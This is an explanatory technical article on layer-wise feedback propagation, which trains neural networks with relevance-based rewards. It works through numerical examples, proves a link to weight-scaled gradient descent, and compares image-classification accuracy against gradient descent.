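Multiplying by o_c instead of its sign avoids this, because the division then cancels o_c and leaves y_c − σ(o_c), the gap between the right answer and the network's estimate, which is never larger than 1. This output-and-sigmoid reward was the main one in the 2023 version. Both it and the softmax reward equal the output times the negative derivative of a standard classification loss, which ties LFP closely to gradient descent in ReLU networks.

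For regression, where the network predicts a quantity y, Weber and colleagues suggest the reward (y − o) · sign(o) or (y − o)³ · sign(o). With the cubed version, the reward for an error of 2 is 64 times as large, in absolute size, as the reward for an error of 0.5. The shares z_ij / z_j also measure what moved a neuron away from zero, which suits a class score but may be less useful for a house price than measuring what moved the prediction away from the average price. A different reference value would change the size and direction of the updates. Weber and colleagues kept zero as the reference in their own test on Californian house prices.

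Spiking networks, whose neurons send all-or-nothing pulses (spikes) over a series of time steps, need a reward based on spike counts. In the 2025 version, an output neuron for the right class gets a reward near 1 while it fires in well under half the steps, and near 0 once it fires in well over half. With 25 steps, the reward is 0.92 for 10 spikes and less than 0.001 for 20. For a wrong class, the reward is near −1 when the neuron fires most of the time and near 0 when it is mostly silent. A few stray spikes therefore barely change the reward, which makes the signal less sensitive to noise.

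### A worked update

The example network from the earlier sections has an output of 1.5 and a target of 2. The initial reward is the output times the gap to the target, 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The basic rule gives h1 a local reward of (2/1.5) · 0.75 = 1 and h2 a local reward of (−0.5/1.5) · 0.75 = −0.25, which sum to the initial 0.75.

| Connection | Weight | Reward r_ij | Update d_ij | Weight after one step |
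|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 to output | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| h2 to output | −0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.475 |
| x1 to h1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.05 |
| x2 to h1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| x1 to h2 | −1 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −1.025 |
| x2 to h2 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.95 |

The last column uses η = 0.1. The two connections with negative rewards, h2 to the output and x2 to h2, become weaker, and the other four become stronger. The connection from x1 to h2 has a negative weight and a positive reward, so its weight becomes more negative.

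With the new weights, h1 is 2.15, h2 is 0.875 and the output is about 1.95. If the program had added r_ij instead of d_ij, the output would have reached only 1.88, because both negative weights would have moved the wrong way. Gradient descent took the same network to 2.08 at the same learning rate. The two methods gave identical new values for the four weights of size 1, but LFP moved the two weights of size 0.5 half as far as gradient descent did.

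### Neurons without a useful derivative

LRP's rules need no derivatives, so LFP works even with activation functions that jump. Suppose the two hidden neurons are step neurons, which output 1 when their pre-activation is positive and 0 otherwise. Both now output 1, and the network's output is 0.5. The slope of a step is zero everywhere except at the jump, so backpropagation gives a gradient of zero for all four weights in the first layer.

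LFP still gives them a signal. The reward is 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, of which h1 receives 1.5 and h2 receives −0.75. The first step lowers the pre-activation of h2 from 1 to 0.625, but the neuron still outputs 1. Two more steps bring the pre-activation below zero, and h2 switches off. Switching h2 off is correct because it was lowering an output that needed to rise, and a gradient could not have found this change.

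LFP requires the activation function to preserve signs, so that positive pre-activations never give negative outputs and negative ones never give positive outputs. ReLU, tanh and the step function meet this requirement, but the sigmoid doesn't, since it turns a pre-activation of −1 into an output of 0.27. If that neuron receives a positive reward, LFP pushes the pre-activation further below zero, which lowers the output when the reward should raise it.

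### Small denominators, momentum and optimisers

As in LRP, dividing by z_j is unstable when a neuron's contributions nearly cancel, so in practice Weber and colleagues use the ε-rule for both the backward pass and the update:

d_ij = |w_ij| · a_i / (z_j + ε · sign(z_j)) · r_j

LRP users sometimes choose a large ε to clean up a heatmap. The 2023 version of LFP set ε to 0.000001, which changes nothing unless z_j is almost zero. A large value would weaken the signal at every layer. With ε = 0.5, the update to the top weight of the worked network falls from 1.0 to 0.75, and the update to the weight from x1 to h1 falls from 0.5 to 0.3.

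Momentum, which blends each new update with the previous ones, works as it does in gradient descent:

d (used) = α · d (previous) + (1 − α) · d (new)

With α = 0.9, nine tenths of each step comes from past updates. This helps LFP in particular, because a connection that contributes nothing to the current output gets no update and passes no reward backward. Momentum keeps updating such a connection for a while if it was active on recent examples. Weber and colleagues also suggest adding noise to the activations, which gives inactive neurons a chance to contribute.

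The researchers' software makes these standard techniques available at once. PyPI's *Gradient-free Neural Network Training based on Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP)* describes how the package changes the backward pass of PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks. The initial reward enters at the output in place of the usual derivative of the loss. The program then stores −d_ij where the optimiser, the routine that adjusts the weights, reads the gradient. Optimisers subtract gradients, so the minus sign turns the step into an addition.

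The choice of optimiser can weaken the effect of the factor |w_ij|, however. Adam, one of the most popular optimisers, divides each weight's step by a running average of the size of its recent steps. Because |w_ij| multiplies every update to a given weight and changes slowly, this division largely cancels it. Weber and colleagues used Adam in some of their experiments, including the 2023 comparison of rules on VGG-16, so those experiments are a weaker test of the weight scaling than the ones with plain gradient-style steps.

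### Normalisation layers and skip connections

LRP users merge batch normalisation into a neighbouring layer when they explain a finished network. They can't do this in the same way during training, because batch normalisation recomputes its averages for every batch, and its scale and shift are weights that need updates. The 2023 version avoided the problem by excluding networks with batch normalisation.

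The basic rule alone would handle normalisation layers badly. Suppose a neuron's value is 5, the batch average is 4 and the standard deviation is 1, so the normalised value is 1. The contributions are 5 from the neuron and −4 from subtracting the average. The basic rule would send five times the reward back to the neuron and −4 times the reward to the average, where there is no weight to update. In 2025, Weber and colleagues added a special rule for batch normalisation, though they describe it as new and in need of testing with more models. They apply the same rule to layer normalisation in transformers, where they take the average and variance over the features of one example instead of over the batch.

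A skip connection adds the activations of an earlier layer directly to the output of a later one, so that a signal can bypass the layers between them. The addition has no weights, so the reward only has to be divided between the two routes. The basic rule divides it in proportion to what each route contributes. If the bypass carries 3 and the layers contribute 1, a reward of 2 splits into 1.5 for the bypass and 0.5 for the layers. The earlier layer then adds the 1.5 to whatever comes back through the layers. If the two contributions nearly cancel, the shares become very large, as they do inside a single neuron.

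### The Hebbian reading

Hebbian learning is a simple model of how connections between brain cells change. A connection gets stronger when the cells at both ends are active together:

Δw_ij = η · a_i · a_j

In reward-modulated Hebbian learning, a third factor determines whether the connection strengthens or weakens. This factor might represent a chemical such as dopamine, released after a success. Weber and colleagues call the LFP update "Hebbian-like". It multiplies the sending neuron's activity a_i by the local reward r_j, which replaces the receiving neuron's activity, and scales the result by |w_ij| / z_j. Given r_j, the update uses only information available at the connection's two ends.

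The resemblance is loose, though. In a ReLU network, the local reward r_j is proportional to the receiving neuron's activation, and dividing by z_j cancels this factor. The update therefore treats two active neurons with the same influence on the rewarded outputs equally, however strongly each one fires, whereas Hebb's rule would favour the more active one. The local reward also has to travel backward through the same weights that carried the signal forward. A brain would need some way to do this beyond a single dose of dopamine spread over many cells.

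Still, the reading separates finding each neuron's local reward from using it to update the weights, two steps that backpropagation combines. The update formula would also work with local rewards from another source. Weber and colleagues suggest that these might come from other explanation methods, or from methods with no backward pass, which would be particularly useful for spiking networks.

### The cost of one step

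LFP needs one forward pass and one backward pass per batch, as backpropagation does. For each layer, the program first computes s_j = r_j / z_j for every neuron. The rest is then

r_i = a_i · Σ_j w_ij s_j and d_ij = |w_ij| · a_i · s_j

The sum multiplies by the weights, as backpropagation does, and the second formula multiplies an input activation by a signal from the layer above, as a gradient does. The extra work is one division per neuron and a few multiplications, so computation grows with network size at the same rate as in backpropagation. For comparison, Weber and colleagues also ran particle swarm optimisation, a gradient-free trial-and-error method that moves a population of candidate networks toward the best ones found so far. It had to evaluate all 1,000 candidates at each step.

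According to PyPI, LRP is also patented and free to use only for personal and scientific purposes, and the LFP package's licence has matching terms.

### Why rules for explaining do not suit training

LRP users often choose rules that treat positive and negative contributions differently. The basic rule tends to give noisy heatmaps, and *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) presents the αβ-rule as LRP's remedy for this noise. The paper focuses on the positive-only setting, α = 1 and β = 0, because its heatmaps are so clear. According to Arras and colleagues, the usual practice is to use the ε-rule for language and the αβ- or γ-rule for the convolutional layers of image networks.

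The 2023 version of LFP tried this approach for training. With z_j⁺ and z_j⁻ again as the sums of a neuron's positive and negative contributions, its αβ-rule gives these updates:

- d_ij = α · (|w_ij| a_i / z_j⁺) · sign(z_j) · r_j for a positive contribution
- d_ij = −β · (|w_ij| a_i / z_j⁻) · sign(z_j) · r_j for a negative one

The factor sign(z_j), which LRP's own rule does not have, is there because the reward applies to the neuron's actual output, including its sign. Weber and colleagues also designed a rule for training, called z⁺z⁻, which treats both kinds of contribution alike but divides by the sum of their sizes:

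d_ij = |w_ij| · a_i / (|z_j⁺| + |z_j⁻|) · sign(z_j) · r_j

Both rules limit how large relevance values become when contributions nearly cancel. In the earlier example, the basic rule turned contributions of 1 and −0.99 into relevance values of 100 and −99. The αβ-rule with α = 2 and β = 1 gives 2 and −1 instead, and the z⁺z⁻-rule gives about 0.5 and −0.5.

In the worked network, where nothing nearly cancels, the rules give these updates:

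| Connection | Basic | α = 2, β = 1 | α = 1, β = 0 | z⁺z⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 to output | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| h2 to output | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.15 |
| x1 to h1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.375 | 0.3 |
| x2 to h1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.375 | 0.3 |
| x1 to h2 | −0.25 | −0.75 | 0 | −0.05 |
| x2 to h2 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Output after one step | 1.95 | 2.55 | 1.77 | 1.74 |

With α = 1 and β = 0, half the weights do not change. h2 lowers an output that should rise, but the rule can't correct this because it ignores negative contributions. Leaving out the evidence against a class may make a heatmap easier to read, but in training it prevents updates to the connections that most need them.

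The setting α = 2 and β = 1 does correct h2, but it overshoots the target by more than the original error. A lower learning rate would fix that in a network with two layers of weights. In a deep network, the reward's growth compounds from layer to layer. Weber and colleagues estimate that the reward grows by a factor of 1.5 per layer on average if positive and negative connections are equally common. Over the 15 steps from the top to the bottom layer of VGG-16, it would grow by a factor of more than 400, so no single learning rate suits both the top and bottom layers.

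Their 2023 experiment on VGG-16, with 20 classes of photographs, fits this account. When the network started from random weights, the ε-rule matched gradient descent and every other choice did significantly worse. The αβ-rule with α = 2 and β = 1 did no better than guessing. Using the ε-rule in the top layers and one of the other rules in the convolutional layers worked better than using z⁺z⁻ in every layer, but worse than using ε in every layer. When the network started from weights trained on 1,000 classes, only the αβ-rule on all layers did clearly worse than the rest. Cruder credit assignment seems to be enough when the network already has useful features.

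Binder and colleagues compare their limit on αβ scores to gradient clipping, a common safeguard that caps the size of a gradient. Their limit is a weak safeguard for training. For a starting relevance of 1, it restricts the range of scores to 1 when β = 0. When β = 1, the limit quadruples with each layer and passes 3 billion at 16 layers. Actual scores may stay far below that, but the theory does not guarantee a manageable update.

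With positive-only rules, the relevance in early layers also tends to depend very little on which output it came from. Sixt and colleagues found that, on VGG-16, the z⁺-rule's maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical. In training, the early layers would therefore receive nearly the same pattern of credit whichever class was rewarded, and only its overall size and sign would vary. The setting α = 2 and β = 1 had the same problem in their tests, while the basic rule avoids it.

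A 2023 result seems to favour the split rules, though their benefit in actual training was small. In very deep networks, gradients for neighbouring inputs become almost unrelated, like random noise, and the same happened to rewards under the ε-rule. Under z⁺z⁻, rewards stayed similar for similar inputs even with 500 hidden layers, but a signal can also be stable because it hardly responds to anything. Training with the split rules held up better as depth increased, yet accuracy had already dropped considerably at six hidden layers and was no better than chance at 20.

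By 2025, Weber and colleagues had dropped most of these rules. They argue that updating positive and negative contributions to different degrees could destabilise training and lead to worse solutions. They kept the ε-rule because numerical stability matters for both explanation and training. Some of AttnLRP's rules for transformers also carry over because they handle the softmax and the multiplication of activations. These operations have no weights, so the rules only need to pass the reward on to the layers that do.

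## When relevance updates match gradient descent and when they differ

In a ReLU network, layer-wise feedback propagation can give the same updates as gradient descent, except that each step is multiplied by the size of the weight. Weber and colleagues proved this for the basic rule, provided that each output neuron's initial reward is its output times the negative derivative of the loss:

r_c = o_c · (−dL/do_c)

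Every weight then changes by

Δw_ij = −η · |w_ij| · dL/dw_ij

This update is called weight-scaled gradient descent. The output-and-softmax and output-and-sigmoid rewards from the previous section both have the required form.

### The proof

The main step is to show that every neuron's local reward is r_j = −a_j · dL/da_j. As with the proof about gradient times input, the argument works backward from the output:

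1. An output neuron has no activation function, so a_c = o_c and the claim is the definition of the initial reward.
2. The claim then passes down one layer at a time by the same steps as in that proof, with r in place of R and −dL/da_j in place of g_j.
3. The LFP update is d_ij = |w_ij| · a_i · r_j / z_j. An active neuron has a_j = z_j, so r_j / z_j = −dL/da_j and d_ij = −|w_ij| · dL/dw_ij. For an inactive neuron, both sides are zero.

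In the worked network, the gradient for the weight from h2 to the output is −0.5, so gradient descent moves the weight by 0.5 times the learning rate. The weight itself is −0.5, and multiplying the 0.5 step by the weight's size gives 0.25, the LFP update found earlier. The other weight of size 0.5 also moved half as far as under gradient descent, for the same reason.

Conversely, dividing the learning rate of each nonzero weight by |w_ij| turns LFP into ordinary gradient descent. The proof also covers any activation function made of straight lines that meet at zero, such as the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant instead of setting them to zero.

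Strictly, the theorem only identifies the LFP update, although Weber and colleagues present it as a proof that LFP converges. For small steps, the loss changes by about −η · Σ |w_ij| · (dL/dw_ij)², which is never positive, so training moves downhill. But it can stop at a point where some gradients are not zero, if the corresponding weights are zero.

### What the weight factor does

The update can be rewritten as a multiplication:

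w (new) = w · (1 − η · sign(w) · dL/dw)

In weight-scaled gradient descent, a given gradient therefore changes a weight by the same percentage whatever the weight's size. Suppose the learning rate η is 0.01 and the derivative stays at −1. Gradient descent takes 99 steps to raise a weight from 0.01 to 1, and weight-scaled gradient descent takes 463. Going from 0.5 to 1 takes 50 steps with gradient descent and 70 with the weight-scaled version.

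The bracket stays positive as long as η · |dL/dw| is less than 1, so with small steps a weight can't cross zero. A weight that starts with the wrong sign can only shrink until it has little effect, and other weights have to compensate for it. Momentum can still carry a weight across zero, because it includes steps from when the weight was larger.

On three small test problems, Weber and colleagues found that LFP did as well as gradient descent with a learning rate about a hundredth as large. The theorem does not explain this. Since most weights in a network are smaller than 1, we would expect LFP to need a higher learning rate than gradient descent. One possible cause is that the program added up the updates from each batch of 128 examples instead of averaging them.

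### Why the solutions are sparse

A sparse network has a few large weights and many that are close to zero. Weight scaling favours such solutions when several weights could do the same job. For example, suppose a neuron with no activation function receives inputs of 1 and 0.5 and should output 2, and both weights start at 0.1. With very small steps, the two methods end at these weights:

| Method | First weight | Second weight | Ratio |
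|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 1.58 | 0.84 | 1.9 |
| Weight-scaled gradient descent | 1.79 | 0.42 | 4.2 |

Both pairs give the right output. The first weight grows faster under either method because its input is larger. With weight scaling, its steps also get larger as it grows, so it corrects most of the error before the second weight has changed much.

In *Position-based Scaled Gradient for Model Quantization and Pruning*, Kim, Yoo and Kwak (2020) arrived at nearly the same update without using relevance. To make networks easier to compress, they multiplied each derivative by the weight's distance from a chosen target value, plus a small constant. For pruning, which deletes the smallest weights, the target is zero and the factor is |w| + ε, which, unlike the factor in LFP, allows a zero weight to change.

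Kim and colleagues proved that, for small steps, the method is the same as ordinary gradient descent on a warped version of the weights. If ε is negligible, the warped weight is v = 2 · sign(w) · √|w|. Increasing w from 0 to 0.01 increases v by 0.2, while increasing w from 1 to 1.01 increases v by only about 0.01. Solutions near zero therefore take up more of the warped space, and Kim and colleagues argue informally that gradient descent is more likely to reach them.

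The weight factor can produce networks that are easy to prune without relevance propagation. In one test, a 32-layer image classifier was trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and its smallest weights were then deleted without further training. With 20% of the weights deleted, accuracy was 69.4% after ordinary training and 69.6% after scaled training. With 90% deleted, accuracy was 64.3% after scaled training but 1.0%, no better than guessing, after ordinary training.

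In *Powerpropagation*, Schwarz, Jayakumar and colleagues (2021) got a similar effect by changing the network instead of the update. They replaced each weight w with v · |v|^(α−1) and trained v. When α = 2 and the steps are small, this is weight-scaled gradient descent on w, apart from a constant factor of 4. Weights that started near zero were much less likely to survive pruning, although some still grew large enough to do so. Unlike LFP, Powerpropagation does not scale the biases, and Schwarz and colleagues warned that getting stuck near zero might matter more for biases than for weights.

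Adam largely cancels the effect of scaling the gradient by the weight factor. The effect remains if Adam first computes its step from the unscaled gradient and the program then multiplies that step by the weight factor. The same order should work for LFP in a ReLU network.

The drawback is slower and less reliable training. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that this can be worth accepting, because an optimiser affects which solution training finds as well as how fast it finds it. They note that the learning rate and the strength of the scaling need careful tuning to reach equally good solutions.

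### Multiplicative updates

Exponentiated gradient descent is an older method in which every update is a multiplication:

w (new) = w · exp(−η · sign(w) · dL/dw)

*What Do Synaptic Weight Distributions Tell Us About Learning in the Brain?*, an article from the Quebec AI institute Mila, describes this update for positive weights as taking the logarithm of a weight, applying the gradient step to it and converting back. The sum of many small changes to the logarithms tends to follow a bell curve, which gives the weights themselves a long-tailed distribution, with many small weights and a few large ones.

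For small steps, the exponentiated update is almost identical to weight-scaled gradient descent. If the gradient times the learning rate is 0.1, the exponentiated update multiplies a positive weight by 0.905 and the weight-scaled update multiplies it by 0.9. If the product is 1.5, the exponentiated update multiplies the weight by 0.22, while the weight-scaled update multiplies it by −0.5 and so changes its sign, which an exponentiated update can never do.

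The advantage on sparse problems can be proved in a simple setting. *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (2024) analyses a version of the update for linear prediction that starts with equal weights and keeps their total size fixed. When only one input matters, its weight can dominate all the others after a single step.

In deep networks, multiplicative updates can make weights grow exponentially, and they keep each weight's sign fixed, which limits what the network can represent. Bernstein, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Learning compositional functions via multiplicative weight updates*, introduced a multiplicative version of Adam that caps the size of the weights to limit their growth. Nishida, Kıral and colleagues (2025), in *Log-Normal Multiplicative Dynamics for Stable Low-Precision Training of Large Networks*, represented each weight as the difference between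 two positive numbers, so that its sign can change. They also added noise and a term that shrinks large weights, and trained a vision transformer and the language model GPT-2 from scratch.

LFP has the same problem with signs when the steps are small. Weber and colleagues suggest that dividing by z_j limits the updates when weights grow too large, but it doesn't do so under the conditions of the theorem, because r_j is proportional to z_j and z_j cancels.

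### The stabilising constant and batch normalisation

The theorem applies to the basic rule, but in practice Weber and colleagues use the ε-rule, which they warn can change the sign of an update as well as its size. Suppose that under the basic rule a neuron receives a reward of 1 by one route and −0.9 by another, for a total of 0.1. If the first route passes through a neuron with a pre-activation of 0.1 and the second through one with a pre-activation of 2, setting ε = 0.5 changes the rewards to 0.17 and −0.72, and the total to −0.55.

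With the tiny ε used, however, LFP in a plain ReLU network should stay very close to weight-scaled gradient descent unless many neurons are barely active.

Batch normalisation causes a bigger difference. Changing one activation also changes the batch's average and standard deviation, and the true gradient includes those effects. With the theorem's rewards, the LFP rule for batch normalisation gives the gradient with the average and standard deviation held constant, so it ignores some of the ways that one example affects the others in its batch.

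### Other activation functions

Backpropagation multiplies the error signal at each neuron by the slope of its activation function φ at the current pre-activation z. LFP multiplies it by φ(z)/z instead, which is the average slope between 0 and z if φ(0) = 0. Apart from the weight factor, the rest of the calculation is the same. The theorem holds for ReLU because the two multipliers are equal there. For other functions they can be very different:

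| Activation function | Pre-activation z | Slope at z | φ(z)/z |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| tanh | 3 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| SiLU | −2 | −0.09 | 0.12 |
| Step | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Sigmoid | −1 | 0.20 | −0.27 |

For tanh, the LFP and gradient descent multipliers are both always positive, but LFP's is much larger where the curve is flat. This changes how much each path through the network contributes to the total update for a weight in a lower layer, so that update can have a different sign than it would under gradient descent.

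SiLU is a smooth alternative to ReLU, equal to z · σ(z). As z decreases from zero, SiLU falls to a minimum of about −0.28 near z = −1.28, then rises back toward zero. To the left of the minimum its slope is negative, but φ(z)/z equals σ(z), which is always positive. LFP and gradient descent therefore move the weights in opposite directions there.

Weber and colleagues showed this with a single SiLU neuron whose two inputs were both 1. They started the weights at either (0.5, 0.5) or (−1, −1), giving pre-activations of 1 and −2, and took ten steps:

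- When the aim was to lower the output, gradient descent found the minimum. LFP went past it and kept lowering the pre-activation, so the output crept back toward zero.
- When the aim was to raise the output, LFP moved toward large positive pre-activations from both starting points. Gradient descent did so only from (0.5, 0.5). From (−1, −1), it lowered the pre-activation further and got stuck with an output near zero.

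In the second case, LFP could move negative weights past zero because the reward, unlike the theorem's, did not shrink with the output. Neither method is always right. The gradient uses the function's slope at the current point, while LFP treats the function as a straight line through zero. For SiLU, the error when lowering the output is small because the function never rises above zero for negative inputs.

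### Why activations must preserve sign

LFP needs activation functions that preserve sign because the multiplier φ(z)/z is negative when a neuron's output and pre-activation have opposite signs. A negative multiplier reverses the updates to the neuron's incoming weights and the feedback it sends to lower layers.

The sigmoid breaks this condition for every negative pre-activation, even though it is tanh rescaled and shifted upward. This happens because LRP treats zero as the neutral value, but the sigmoid, unlike tanh, outputs 0.5 when its input is zero. Weber and colleagues suggest flipping the reward's sign whenever the output and pre-activation have opposite signs. This would correct the update's direction but not its size, because σ(z)/z becomes enormous near z = 0.

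An activation function that preserves sign is necessary but does not guarantee that LFP updates go in the right direction. SiLU preserves sign, yet LFP can still move a SiLU unit the wrong way because the function is not always increasing.

### How neurons fall silent

In gradient descent, the update to a connection's weight is multiplied by the sending neuron's activation, and the signal passed back through the connection is multiplied by the weight. A zero activation therefore stops only the update, and a zero weight stops only the signal. In layer-wise feedback propagation (LFP), the update and the signal are each multiplied by both the activation and the weight, so both stop if either value is zero.

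For ReLU neurons with negative pre-activations, this makes no difference, because the zero slope also blocks the gradient. Step neurons are more vulnerable under LFP. When they are active, their multiplier is 1/z, which is 1 at z = 1 but 10 at z = 0.1. A neuron with a negative reward therefore receives larger updates as it approaches the threshold, where its output drops from 1 to 0 at once, while a ReLU neuron's output would have faded gradually.

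When a step neuron is inactive on an example, LFP cannot use that example to update the neuron's incoming weights. In the previous section's step-function network, LFP switched off h2. If a later example with the same inputs needed a lower output, LFP could not switch h2 back on. The neuron can recover only through other examples on which it is still active. If a whole layer is inactive, the layers below it receive no feedback.

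Weber and colleagues saw the number of silent neurons in step-function networks rise quickly during the first few training steps. Adding a little noise to the activations helped.

### Rewards that match no loss

Most of the proof does not require a loss function. For any initial rewards, LFP in a ReLU network is backpropagation with weight-scaled steps, starting from an error signal of −r_c/o_c at each output. If this signal is the derivative of a loss, LFP performs weight-scaled gradient descent on that loss. If not, LFP still computes its updates in the same way.

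Weber and colleagues tested a reward that penalises each wrong class that scores higher than the right class. The penalty is −1 if the wrong class's output is positive, and it disappears abruptly when the right class overtakes it. No differentiable loss has a derivative that jumps like this. The penalty is then divided by the output, so a wrong class with a score of 3 gets a push of −1/3, while one with a score of 0.5 gets −2. Wrong classes with higher scores therefore get weaker corrections, which may be one reason training with this reward was unstable.

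Gradient methods can also use such rewards if the task is recast as reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different actions and learns from the results. Weber and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that recasting the task can make it harder to solve.

### Gradient descent under another name

For a ReLU network with a standard loss, LFP is nearly the same as gradient descent. Multiplying each ordinary gradient by the size of its weight would give the same updates, and the pruning results of Kim and colleagues suggest that this would also produce the sparsity. The modified-gradient method that Arras and colleagues used to implement LRP would also work for much of LFP.

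The stronger part of the case for LFP is that it can also run where useful gradients do not exist, as with step functions. It is still backpropagation there, but with a different multiplier, φ(z)/z, at each neuron. This multiplier can provide a signal where the true slope is zero, but the theorem no longer guarantees that a small step will improve the reward. "Gradient-free" accurately describes the calculation, but LFP is much closer to backpropagation than to trial-and-error methods that need no backward pass. Its value for step functions depends on whether φ(z)/z works better in experiments than other substitutes for the slope.

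### Other credit assignment rules

Researchers have proposed several other ways to avoid parts of backpropagation:

| Method | Signal sent backward | Slope used for that signal | Backward connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | Error | True slope | Same weights as forward |
| Surrogate gradients | Error | Smooth substitute | Same weights as forward |
| Feedback alignment | Error | True slope | Fixed random weights |
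| Target propagation | Target activations | None required | Separate feedback network |
| LFP | Reward | φ(z)/z | Same weights as forward |

Surrogate gradients are the closest alternative for step functions. The forward pass keeps the step, but the backward pass uses the slope of a smooth function. In one experiment on spiking networks, Weber and colleagues compared LFP with a surrogate whose slope is 1/(1 + 25|x|)², where x is the distance from the threshold. The slope is 1 at the threshold and 0.08 at a distance of 0.1, so a neuron just below the threshold still gets a signal and can switch back on, whereas with LFP it gets no signal. But someone has to choose the surrogate's shape and width, and they argue that smooth substitutes could be very inefficient on hardware built for all-or-nothing signals.

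Feedback alignment addresses a different problem. Backpropagation reuses the forward weights to send signals back, which is implausible in a brain. Feedback alignment sends them back through fixed random weights instead, and the forward weights gradually come to match these. It still needs the slope of each activation function, so it does not help with step functions. It also does poorly on convolutional networks, although Hanut and Kadmon matched backpropagation's performance by letting the feedback weights learn (*Training Large Neural Networks With Low-Dimensional Error Feedback*, 2025).

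*A projection-based framework for gradient-free and parallel learning* (2025) describes a variant called direct feedback alignment, which sends the output error straight to every hidden layer through random weights. This avoids what *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training* (2026) calls backward locking, in which each layer has to wait for all the layers above it to finish. LFP has both problems these methods address, since it reuses the forward weights and works through the layers in order.

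Target propagation gives each layer target activations and adjusts the layer's weights to get closer to them. It can send useful targets back through step functions, but it needs a second network to produce them. In *Fixed-Weight Difference Target Propagation*, Shibuya, Inoue and colleagues (2023) explain that coordinating the training of the two networks takes careful tuning. Their version keeps the feedback weights fixed, and Etter takes its success as a sign that those weights may not need training. LFP needs no second network, but it can't reach a silent neuron.

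## How well networks trained on relevance perform

In Weber and colleagues' tests on image classifiers, layer-wise feedback propagation (LFP) usually came within a few percentage points of gradient descent. The researchers also used LFP to train networks that gradient descent can't train directly, and measured how many weights they could remove from LFP-trained networks before the networks stopped working. Most of these experiments are in the 2025 journal version of the paper, and a few are only in the 2023 version.

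### Image classification

The main comparison used three networks. The smallest was a convolutional network similar to VGG-16. It was trained from random weights for 50 epochs (passes through the training data) on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have 10 and 100 classes.

The other two were VGG-16 and ResNet-18, an 18-layer network with skip connections and batch normalisation. They learned to recognise 200 species of bird, several types of skin lesion and 11 kinds of food. Training lasted 100 epochs and started from weights pretrained by gradient descent on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

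Gradient descent used the standard classification loss, and LFP used the ε-rule with a reward that matches that loss. The table shows each ReLU network's percentage accuracy on test images, averaged over three runs.

| Network | Images | Starting weights | LFP | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small VGG-like | CIFAR-10 | Random | 82.2 | 84.1 |
| Small VGG-like | CIFAR-100 | Random | 49.0 | 52.0 |
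| VGG-16 | Birds | Pretrained | 72.9 | 71.6 |
| VGG-16 | Skin lesions | Pretrained | 86.5 | 87.1 |
| VGG-16 | Food | Pretrained | 91.7 | 91.9 |
| ResNet-18 | Birds | Pretrained | 66.7 | 70.4 |
| ResNet-18 | Skin lesions | Pretrained | 85.1 | 86.0 |
| ResNet-18 | Food | Pretrained | 90.9 | 91.7 |

Gradient descent did better than LFP in seven of the eight tests. LFP did better only on birds with VGG-16, by a margin larger than the variation between runs. The scores for skin lesions are less impressive than they look, because a network that always chose the most common class would score 50.6%.

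In the networks without batch normalisation, LFP with a tiny ε is almost exactly weight-scaled gradient descent, so those rows mostly show the effect of the weight scaling. Weber and colleagues also blame this scaling for LFP's slightly lower accuracy. On all three image sets, LFP did worse relative to gradient descent with ResNet-18 than with VGG-16. One possible reason is the LFP rule for batch normalisation, which ignores part of the true gradient, but the two networks also differ in other ways.

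Both methods used the same peak learning rate in each test, which may have favoured one of them. In the 2023 version, Weber and colleagues trained two small networks on CIFAR-10 at three learning rates, with five runs each. The two methods did about equally well at their best learning rates, which differed.

### Training from scratch

Six of the eight tests show only that LFP can adapt a network that gradient descent has already trained. ImageNet training gives a network general-purpose detectors for edges, textures and shapes, and a new task may need only modest changes to them. LFP had to build such detectors itself only in the two CIFAR tests, where it scored 1.9 and 3.0 points lower than gradient descent. These tests were also undemanding, since gradient descent reached only 52% on CIFAR-100 with this small network, while the 32-layer classifier in Kim and colleagues' pruning test still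 had 69% accuracy after losing a fifth of its weights.

Training from scratch may be harder with LFP partly because its small steps rarely change a weight's sign. In their 2023 experiment with VGG-16 and 20 classes, Weber and colleagues counted the weights that changed sign from one epoch to the next, and found that gradient descent changed the most. When the network started from random weights, the methods that changed more signs tended to be more accurate, but with pretrained weights this hardly mattered. In a test on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the signs stopped changing as soon as training switched from gradient descent to LFP.

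A pretrained network's weights already have mostly useful signs, whereas random weights are as likely to have the wrong sign as the right one. Wrong initial signs can't be a severe obstacle, since the ε-rule matched gradient descent on the 20-class task even from random weights. But Weber and colleagues wrote in 2023 that LFP often had difficulty training from scratch, and suggested it might be best suited to adapting existing networks.

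### Other activation functions

The same experiment also replaced ReLU with five other activation functions. One of them, the exponential linear unit (ELU), leaves positive numbers unchanged and curves smoothly toward −1 for negative ones. Each table cell gives the accuracy of LFP first and gradient descent second.

| Network and images | SiLU | ELU | tanh | Sigmoid | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
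| Small VGG-like, CIFAR-10 | 77.1 / 85.3 | 82.7 / 85.2 | 78.8 / 80.7 | 10.0 / 10.0 | 10.0 / 16.0 |
| Small VGG-like, CIFAR-100 | 45.7 / 55.8 | 51.0 / 55.5 | 20.6 / 51.1 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 2.4 |
| VGG-16, birds | 72.6 / 71.7 | 0.5 / 69.9 | 1.0 / 5.3 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 2.8 |
| VGG-16, food | 91.2 / 91.2 | 91.0 / 90.7 | 30.9 / 31.3 | 14.9 / 14.9 | 14.9 / 33.0 |
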